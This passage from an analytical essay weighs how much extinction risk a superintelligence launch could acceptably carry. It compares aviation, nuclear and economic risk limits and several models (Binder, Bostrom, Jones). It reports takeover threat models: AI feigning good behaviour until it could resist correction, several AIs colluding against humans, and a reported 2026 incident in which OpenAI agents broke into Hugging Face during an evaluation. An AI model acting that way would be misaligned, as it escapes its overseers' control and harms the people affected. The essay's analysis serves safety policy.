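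The philosopher Huw Price applies similar reasoning to people who dismiss the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticises a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Those who dismiss the danger therefore bear the burden of proof, and they have to consider the chance that they are wrong. If someone puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10 per cent, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. That is a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show whether a launch would be worth the risk.

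Price also suggests taking the accident rate of commercial airlines as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. A risk per flight is the right kind of measure for a single launch, but this one describes how often aircraft have accidents, each of which kills at most a few hundred people. By Kent's method, with eight billion people alive, the same risk of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths.

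## Whether the arrival of superintelligence is a single event

A flight has a beginning and an end, so it is clear what a risk "per flight" covers. Price's airline comparison applies to AI only if creating superintelligence is an equally definite event. Some writers think it is, because they expect humanity to get only one chance to do it safely. Others expect a long series of systems, mistakes and repairs, or a loss of control too gradual to date.

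### Only one try

The case for a single event comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction. Yudkowsky wrote about the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and defended the idea at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026).

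Yudkowsky's argument starts from the first AI that could kill everyone if it tried. People have to learn how to survive such a system by experimenting on weaker ones, because those experiments can fail without killing everyone. But a weaker system that reasons well will predict that an attempt would fail, so its good behaviour may not last once an attempt could succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion.

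He claims only that the lessons from weaker systems may not be enough. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had experience with earlier probes, ground tests and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it still lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant leaked into the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and exploded when the engine restarted.

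Engineers can correct a system's mistakes only while their means of correcting it still works. The Viking 1 lander on Mars accepted software updates by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A plan to correct a superintelligence after launch similarly depends on the superintelligence continuing to accept corrections.

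In Yudkowsky's view, a single event can last a long time and include many small failures that people recover from. In 1940 France could lose a battle and fight another. But after Germany had gone around the Maginot Line, the chain of forts on the French border, and conquered the country, France couldn't go back and build a better line. The invasion took weeks, which was still too fast for the French to use what they learned.

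"Single" therefore means that failure is final, even if it isn't sudden. Finality is enough to give the risk a one-time probability, but it doesn't make that probability high. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that the first sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a person who drinks deadly poison can't learn from it. People drink anyway because the water is so unlikely to be poisoned.

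### How much weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that some failures would be final. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, a reader collected earlier objections to his view. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had accused him of confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Another researcher, Sam Marks, thinks AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after learning enough in safer conditions similar to the real mission.

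The disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. As another commenter objected, Yudkowsky's essay doesn't provide a way to measure that. Historical examples don't either, because the Moon landing supports one side and the Mars Observer supports the other.

The time available for learning also matters. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human level, as it did in the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. In the comments on *The Problem*, a critic wrote that a takeover would look about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human systems. This is one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, the probability depends heavily on how fast developers move. A factor of three would reduce a 30 per cent risk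 to 10 per cent, which is a large improvement but still far above one in a million.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, judged the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. The reviewer thought it depended on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The answer to any of them could greatly change the size of the risk, though a final failure would still be irreversible.

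### Losing control without a launch

Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first time AI could disempower humanity if it tried. One system might do this alone, several might do it by cooperating, or many might each seek power separately, over days or years, until humans had none left.

He thinks people could prevent any single system from becoming strong enough to take over, and should try to. He worries more about systems cooperating. People may need other superintelligent systems to defend against a superintelligent hacker or supervise a superintelligent assistant, and together those systems could become stronger than everyone who might oppose them. If development continues, he thinks AI systems will probably have that much combined power at some point.

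In that case, there may be no launch for a regulator to approve. The critical moment comes when the balance of power shifts far enough. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when this happens, and if they don't, a regulator would have no chance to refuse permission.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) moves further from the idea of a single event. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken societies until a shock causes a collapse they can't recover from. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI has polluted public debate, expanded surveillance and eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and governments dealing with crises at home can't organise a joint response.

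Nobody in that story builds a superintelligence, so it doesn't show that creating one would be gradual. It describes a separate danger that adds to whatever risk the launch carries. This accumulative danger is a state risk whose yearly rate rises as damage builds up, and a yearly limit would suit it better than it suits a launch.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. For the decisive risk, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, and for the accumulative risk, a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share warnings.

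Russell told NDTV that humans could lose control quickly or slowly. In the slow version, office workers, governments and universities hand one task after another to machines and gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves. The whole process still has some probability of ending badly, but it consists of millions of small decisions, and none of them looks like the one that a limit on that probability should apply to.

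### What counts as one trial

Someone who wants to limit the risk has to decide what counts as a trial. It could be each training run, because a dangerous system might act before its developer releases it. It could also be each release, each developer or each year of living with the systems afterwards. The next table uses invented numbers and gives each trial a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

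| What is counted | Number | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if all share one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first system only | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Developers | 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Training runs | 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Years of coexistence | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

In the last column, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that every system has a fatal flaw, which would take effect in the first trial. Real training runs probably fall somewhere between the two columns, because laboratories use similar methods and data but each run can go wrong in its own way. If half of each run's risk came from a shared flaw and half was independent of the other runs, a hundred runs would carry a risk of 4.9 per cent.

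If a shared flaw matters only in systems above a certain level of ability, fifty safe runs below that level reveal nothing about it.

Shared flaws are much more dangerous if people rely on AI systems to restrain one another. Suppose there are five superintelligences, each with a 10 per cent chance of having goals that would lead it to try to take over. If any one of them could succeed alone, the risk is 41 per cent when their flaws are independent and 10 per cent when they share one. If a takeover would need all five, the risk is 1 in 100,000 with independent flaws but still 10 per cent with a shared one. Building the systems in very different ways therefore raises the risk in the first case and greatly lowers it in the second.

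Yudkowsky thinks several superintelligences would reach an agreement among themselves that excluded humans. He also points out that the plan to have them restrain one another can fail only once. Having several systems doesn't give humanity more than one try if that failure would be final.

### After the first success

The first atomic test shows why one success may not end the risk. Compton's three-in-a-million figure didn't include the risk from the nuclear arsenals that the test made possible, and that risk has lasted for more than eighty years.

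A first superintelligence that behaved well could leave a similar state risk behind. Russell asked NDTV, "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?" Because control would have to last forever, exposure to the risk would have no end. Other developers would copy the system, businesses would come to depend on it, and if Russell is right about people losing their skills, they might be unable to manage without it. Withdrawing permission later could be impossible. The risk to weigh in deciding on the first launch therefore includes every later risk that the launch makes unavoidable.

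Carlsmith notes that someone might go on to build an even more powerful system, which would be another critical try. One commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that if the tries never stop, disaster is eventually certain unless the risk of the nth try shrinks faster than 1/n. That is nearly right (strictly, the sum of all the risks has to be finite), but disaster could take a very long time to become likely. If the first system has a 0.1 per cent risk and the nth has 0.1 per cent divided by n, the total risk after a million systems is only 1.4 per cent. If the risk falls with the square of n, the total never exceeds 0.17 per cent.

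In practice, it matters whether the risk falls quickly after the first superintelligence. It might fall if the first system helps people control later ones or stops anyone from building dangerous ones. It might also stay level or rise, because later systems would be more capable and some of their developers less careful. Treating the arrival of superintelligence as one event with one probability is most accurate if success with the first system removes the risk from later ones.

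### Base rates from earlier inventions

What we can infer from history also depends on what we count. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past inventions that might have seemed capable of causing extinction, and none of them caused it. Starting from a standard assumption of ignorance, he estimates the chance that the next such invention will cause extinction as 1 ÷ (2n + 2), where n is the number of harmless inventions so far. That is roughly half the chance given by Littlewood and Strigini's rule for products with a perfect record.

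Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention varies tenfold depending on how he counts inventions, even though the history is the same. Counting them one by one, which implies a total of about 80, gives 0.6 per cent. Grouping them into about nine categories gives 5 per cent, and a third way of counting, which implies about seven inventions, gives 6.3 per cent. He expects all of these figures to be too high, because the method starts from even odds of extinction and ignores everything else people know.

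His comparison with intelligent species has the same problem. About half of the species of very large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, so the base rate is 50 per cent if humans are the only relevant case. If all eight living species of great ape count, the rate falls to about 6 per cent, because the others have caused no known extinctions. If all 450 primate species count, it falls to 0.1 per cent.

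He also collected estimates for known threats, both per event and per year. He uses a chance of about 1 in 11,500 that a wartime biological attack would kill everyone. He counts six such attacks in 200 years, which makes the yearly risk about 1 in 380,000. A government considering an attack should use the risk per attack, because the yearly risk is low mainly because attacks are rare. Likewise, anyone deciding whether to launch a superintelligence should use the risk per launch.

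Freitas-Groff calls his work a rough exercise. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the comparisons. A regulator can't use a range that wide to determine whether a system meets a limit of, say, 1 in 1,000.

### Incidents as precursors

Engineers also learn from precursors, lesser failures that could have grown into accidents. The damaged rubber rings on early Shuttle flights were precursors of the loss of Challenger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had taken unwanted actions during internal use.

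OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded to unwanted actions by the model that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, used the failures to design new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Aviation uses precursors to accidents in much the same way. The episode supports Marks's view that some warnings will come while mistakes are still survivable.

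It is much harder to say how near these incidents came to a catastrophe. A nuclear engineer can use an event tree to estimate how likely a precursor was to lead to core damage. Nobody has an event tree for losing control of a superintelligence, so nobody knows how many barriers were left when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Counting incidents doesn't solve this, since the number may rise because the systems are becoming more dangerous, people are running more of them or monitoring has improved.

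A worn seal behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching, but a capable AI might behave well until it could defeat attempts to stop it. Fixing every visible failure could then leave only hidden ones. An incident is therefore good evidence that safeguards can fail, but a year without incidents is weak evidence that much more capable systems would be safe.

Precursors also help only if people treat them as warnings, which NASA's managers failed to do with the rubber rings. OpenAI at least paused.

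### Approval run by run

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Under such a scheme, each of these runs would count as a trial. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but before a training run there is no finished system to examine. The argument has to rely on what earlier models did and on how well the developer can contain the new one.

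Asking for approval that early makes sense because a model may be able to do serious harm from inside the laboratory, before it is released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI had done something similar the month before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was holding back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". In the meantime it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. Small steps make it more likely that what researchers learn from one model will apply to the next. But if Yudkowsky is right, one of those steps will produce the first system that could defeat humanity. No smaller run will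 have tested a system with that ability, and the people who approve the step may not know it is the critical one.

Approving runs one at a time can also hide the total risk. If developers reuse a safety argument, a mistake in it affects every run that relied on it, so the approvals aren't independent checks. If the arguments fail independently, the risks add up across companies as well as within them. Five companies that each carried out twenty runs, each with a 0.1 per cent risk, would together create a risk of 9.5 per cent, though each company would see only the 2 per cent from its own runs.

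## Converting an annual or hourly limit into a one-time limit

A regulator who approves a training run or a launch needs a risk limit for a single event, but most engineering limits are per hour or per year. There are at least five ways to convert such a limit, each with a different assumption about how much exposure a single event counts as, and the results can differ by a factor of a million. For example, Russell's proposed limit for human extinction, one in 100 million per year, could become a one-time limit of one in 100 million, one in 2 million or 1 per cent.

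### Dropping the unit

The simplest conversion keeps the number and drops the time unit, so a limit of one in 100 million per year becomes one in 100 million for the launch. This treats the launch as one year of exposure. Converting aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour the same way treats the launch as one hour of exposure.

Dropping the time unit from a limit gives a one-time limit that depends on which unit was used. A machine that runs continuously at one failure per billion hours has a yearly failure risk of about 1 in 114,000. Dropping "per year" from that figure gives a one-time limit almost 9,000 times looser than dropping "per hour" from the hourly rate.

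Dropping "per hour" or "per year" from a limit is reasonable when the limit already describes single events, as with the FAA's rule for failures that matter only during landing. It also makes sense if a government requires the total risk of extinction in any calendar year to stay below one in 100 million, including the year of a launch. But the government would have to explain why it chose a year, because a limit of one in 10 million per decade has the same annual average and would permit a launch ten times as risky.

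### Multiplying by the life of the product

Approval of an aircraft or a reactor covers its whole life. Over the expected life of the 737 MAX fleet, one failure condition at the maximum allowed rate has a 35 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A reactor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year has about a 1 in 1,700 chance over 60 years. If approving a superintelligence is like approving an aircraft or a reactor, the exposure period is the system's planned life. Over 60 years, Russell's limit would allow a one-time risk of about 1 in 1.7 million.

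This method would allow a developer who planned to run its system for a thousand years to take a risk of 1 in 100,000 on the first day, but only 1 in 100 million if it planned to replace the system after a year. Losing control of the system would be just as bad in either case.

Also, no one chose the totals for aircraft and reactors as acceptable limits. The 35 per cent chance of a crash comes from multiplying an hourly limit by a very large number of hours, and regulators can tolerate it because they expect to step in after the first accident. A launch could expose people to all of the permitted risk before anyone could step in.

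### Multiplying by the period the decision governs

Another option is to count all the years the decision affects, since the effects of a launch could outlast the system itself. An annual limit of one in 100 million allows a total risk of one in 2 million over 50 years, one in a million over a century, and 1 per cent over a million years. The total reaches 10 per cent after about 10.5 million years.

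This conversion assumes that society can add up the risk it would allow over many years and take it all at once. It also assumes that the launch is the only risk the limit has to cover. If a government allowed a total extinction risk of 1 in 2 million over the next 50 years and used all of it on a launch, it could allow no other risk of extinction until the 50 years were over.

The main objection is that the formula allows more risk the longer the harm lasts, which can't be right for extinction. Because extinction is permanent, the period for a decision that risks it is arguably all of the future, and over an endless period the formula would allow any risk short of certainty.

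Spreading a risk over time also reduces the expected loss. If civilisation spent 10.5 million years at Russell's limit, it would have a 10 per cent chance of ending in that time, and if it did end, it would lose about half of those years on average. The expected loss is therefore about 5 per cent of the 10.5 million years. A launch with a 10 per cent risk could end civilisation at the start, so the expected loss is 10 per cent.

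The difference is much bigger for people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live. Over that time, their total risk at Russell's limit would be 4 in 10 million. A launch with a 10 per cent risk would expose them to 250,000 times as much.

### Comparing each person's risk of death

A regulator could instead calculate how much launching a superintelligence adds to one person's risk of death. British nuclear inspectors treat a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public as unacceptable. If a superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a year of its launch, each person's risk would be 1,000 times that level.

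Both sides of this comparison measure the risk of one person's death, so there is no need to decide how much worse extinction is than a meltdown. The comparison assumes that the disaster would come within the year. It also depends on using a year as the period, though that choice matters less than before. Over 40 years at the British level, a person would accumulate a risk of 0.4 per cent, and 10 per cent is still 25 times that.

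However, the comparison leaves out future generations. Suppose a disease were certain to kill a random tenth of humanity. Each person's risk of death would be 10 per cent, the same as with a 10 per cent chance of extinction. After the disease, more than seven billion survivors could rebuild and have children, but extinction would leave nobody. The calculation of individual risk includes neither Kent's estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives nor the loss of everything people have made and hoped to pass on.

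It also leaves out anything people might gain from the launch. The British rules consider benefits to some extent, since they weigh the cost of further safety measures, but a superintelligence might also cure diseases among the people it puts at risk, a benefit that nuclear plants don't offer.

### Weighing the launch against other dangers

The four conversions so far treat a world without superintelligence as safe. If a superintelligence could prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, for example, people could compare the risk of the launch with the risk it would remove. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, and a successful launch would end them. A 10 per cent launch risk then equals the risk of waiting for:

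−ln(1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.001 per year = 105 years

A 10 per cent risk would be worth taking if the only alternative were never to launch. But launching next year is usually also an option, and waiting a year is better if it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) works out how long to wait if safety research lowers the launch risk by a constant fraction each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

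background hazard ÷ (background hazard + rate of improvement)

If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting improves civilisation's chance of survival until the launch risk reaches about 1 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, that takes about 22 years. Launching immediately gives civilisation a 90 per cent chance of survival, and waiting raises it to 97 per cent, even with the background hazard over those 22 years included.

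| Background hazard per year | Wait that equals a 10% launch risk | Launch when the risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 92,000 years | 1 in 92,000 |
| 0.1% | 105 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10.5 years | 9% |

The top row uses the upper bound on natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. If asteroids and volcanoes were the only other dangers, humanity could wait at little risk until superintelligence was extremely safe. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would have to come almost entirely from human activity, and nobody has a record of past extinctions from which to measure it.

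Binder lists malicious AI systems among the dangers that a superintelligence could defend against. This can make the argument circular. If each company counts its rivals' launches as part of the background hazard, each has a reason to launch earlier, which increases the hazard for the others.

A government may also use the chance of its own destruction instead of humanity's. If it puts that chance at 1 per cent a year, Binder's formula tells it to launch at a risk of about 9 per cent, though humanity as a whole would do better to wait for 1 per cent. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12 to 8 per cent, such a government would want to launch immediately. (In the model it would have launched a few years later anyway, so the technique does harm only if somebody would have used those years to stop it.)

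### Moving faster through dangerous times

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask more broadly whether faster technological progress makes civilisation more or less likely to survive. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Society passes through each level once, and spends less time there when progress is faster. If the total risk is finite, faster progress therefore lowers it, even if the hazard rate rises for a while.

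They give an example with growth of 2 per cent a year, a hazard that starts at 0.1 per cent a year, and a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump forward by ten years would skip a total hazard of about 1.1 per cent and raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. A technology that produced this jump would be worth a one-time risk of at most 1.1 per cent. If the technology instead ended all later dangers, and the only alternative were never to build it, it would be worth a risk of up to 35 per cent. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't estimates of the real hazard.

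The paper also gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard could then rise at first and fall later.

When development itself creates the risk, the effect of speed on total risk depends on how dangerous it is to do several things at once. Suppose society develops new technologies twice as fast and finishes in half the time. If the hazard rate also doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the hazard rate quadruples, the total risk doubles, and if it less than doubles, the total risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't claim to know which of these is true of AI.

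In the abstract of a newer version, dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. This doesn't support launching a superintelligence, because their main results concern all technologies advancing together, while a launch pushes one far ahead of the rest. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer could reduce risk more than changing the overall speed of technological progress. They also assume that governments respond well to danger, and admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

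### How much risk growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Chad Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone, and he weighs the faster growth against that risk. Bostrom describes the model as having a constant yearly risk of extinction, with a planner who chooses how long to run the AI. The total risk that the planner accepts is therefore the yearly risk accumulated over that time.

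The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. According to Jones's slides from 2025, the planner should accept a total risk of 33 per cent if doubling a person's income adds the same amount of well-being however rich the person already is. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists assume, the figure drops to 2 per cent or less, because people who already live comfortably gain little from consuming more but lose everything if they die.

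If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious planner would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Jones reasons that a person is just as dead whether cancer or AI kills them, so only the total risk matters. That is a sensible way for one person to think about their own death, but it doesn't settle what risk humanity should take, because cancer kills people one at a time and leaves others to carry on.

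In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks what they should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety measures. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average economic output per person. This figure doesn't need to be converted to a one-time limit because it applies to a probability of death, not a yearly rate.

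Jones's main example assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent over the next decade, half of which spending could eliminate. The best policy in this example, which places no value on future generations, is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk. Across many combinations of assumptions, the best amount averages more than 8 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The example values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding the whole of a 10 per cent risk would be worth $1 million per person, or nearly 12 years of output. Agencies normally use the $10 million figure for much smaller risks, so it may not apply to one this large.

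This approach resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for a launch, but it implies that a launch is premature while people can still greatly reduce the risk at a reasonable cost.

### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom also sets future generations aside. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with risk x increases life expectancy if:

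(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In Bostrom's analysis, launching now gives a higher average life expectancy than never launching if the risk is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

When waiting makes the launch safer, the acceptable risk is much lower. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's tables is zero for a starting risk of 5 per cent, about eight months for 20 per cent, and about nine years for 50 per cent. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the delay for 20 per cent rises to 2.6 years. In more detailed versions of his model, safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself.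 Bostrom therefore suggests developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully.

Bostrom's formula is nearly the same as Binder's. The biggest difference is the background hazard, which depends on whether future generations count. Binder, who counts them, uses the yearly chance that humanity is destroyed, 0.1 per cent in the example. Bostrom, who does not, uses the yearly chance that a person dies of any cause, 2.5 per cent. With the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable launch risk is about 1 per cent under Binder's formula and about 19 per cent under Bostrom's.

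Bostrom's 2.5 per cent is also too high for calculating a short delay. He chose a constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life, but real people mostly die when they are old. At 2.5 per cent, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.8 per cent. With that rate, his formula says to launch when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, the wait would be about eleven years instead of eight months. (It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.)

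The best launch date also differs from person to person, so no single limit on risk would suit everyone. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who can wait longer.

Some critics reject the whole approach. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and he counts Bostrom's paper among them. Bostrom says a full judgement would have to include other important factors, and that he left the survival of humanity for later work.

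Models like these are also easy to get wrong. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considered whether to pause AI development. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had hidden cases where pausing was the best choice.

### Is the gap too large for units to matter?

Russell's defenders could say that the choice of conversion makes no difference because the risk is far above any reasonable limit. The next table tests this claim with estimates of 10 and 25 per cent, which are typical of those he quotes. A number below 1 means the risk would be acceptable.

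| Method | Highest one-time risk | 10% ÷ that risk | 25% ÷ that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's limit, unit dropped | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 25 million |
| Russell's limit for 50 years | 1 in 2 million | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| British limit on a person's yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Binder, 0.1% background hazard | 0.9% | 11 | 27 |
| Russell's limit for a million years | 1% | 10 | 25 |
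| Jones, cautious planner | 2% | 5 | 12 |
| Bostrom, risk falling 10% a year | 19% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Jones, least cautious planner | 33% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The claim holds for anyone who accepts Russell's limit and counts exposure in years, decades or centuries. Even if the true risk were only 0.1 per cent, it would be 2,000 times the 50-year limit. The limit would reach 0.1 per cent only over a period of many thousands of years.

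The claim also holds, by a smaller margin, for Binder's model and for Jones's cautious planner. A risk of 10 per cent exceeds their limits by a factor of only 5 to 11, so the accuracy of the estimate starts to matter. A true risk of 1 per cent would be acceptable to Jones's cautious planner and very close to the limit in Binder's model.

It fails in the last two rows. Bostrom's model would permit a launch at a 10 per cent risk but require a wait of almost three years at 25 per cent. With the lower death rate, it would also require a wait at 10 per cent. Jones's least cautious planner would accept either risk. These results come from counting large benefits and leaving out future generations, so disagreements with them are about what is at stake, not units.

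### Severity needs its own argument

A comparison can be absurd even when the units match. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a core melt per year, the world's reactors have a 23 per cent chance of at least one core melt over 60 years. That is a plain probability, like a 10 per cent chance of extinction from superintelligence. Someone could therefore argue that societies which accept the higher probability from reactors should accept the lower one from superintelligence.

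The argument fails because a core melt is far less harmful than extinction. At Three Mile Island, the containment held and the country carried on. Accepting a 23 per cent chance of a core melt therefore does not justify accepting a 23 per cent chance of extinction, or even a much smaller one.

A risk threshold specifies both a likelihood, such as 1 in 100,000, and a harm. Converting an annual or hourly limit into a one-time limit changes only the likelihood. To get from a limit for reactor accidents to a limit for extinction, people also need a rule for how much rarer a worse disaster has to be.

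How a limit scales with the number of deaths can matter more than the number of years it covers. The Dutch limit for accidents that kill a hundred people is one in 10 million per year. Tightening it in proportion to deaths, as Kent does, gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for killing eight billion people. The Dutch formula, which divides by the square of the number of deaths, gives about 10⁻²³. These limits differ by a factor of 80 million, whereas counting a million years instead of one changes the limit by a factor of a million. Dutch regulators didn't write their formula for extinction, so squaring may not be right at that scale.

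The limit could reasonably be stricter than proportion alone implies. Nobody would be left to help humanity recover from extinction, the way a country can help a city recover from a disaster, and extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. There are also reasons to allow more risk than a strict rule would, mainly the lives that a safe superintelligence might save. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone who sets a threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

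The risk estimate has to cover the same harm as the limit. Amodei's 25 per cent includes catastrophes other than extinction. If extinction made up a fifth of it, the number to compare with an extinction limit would be 5 per cent. The other 20 per cent would need a separate limit, which could be looser if people could recover from those catastrophes.
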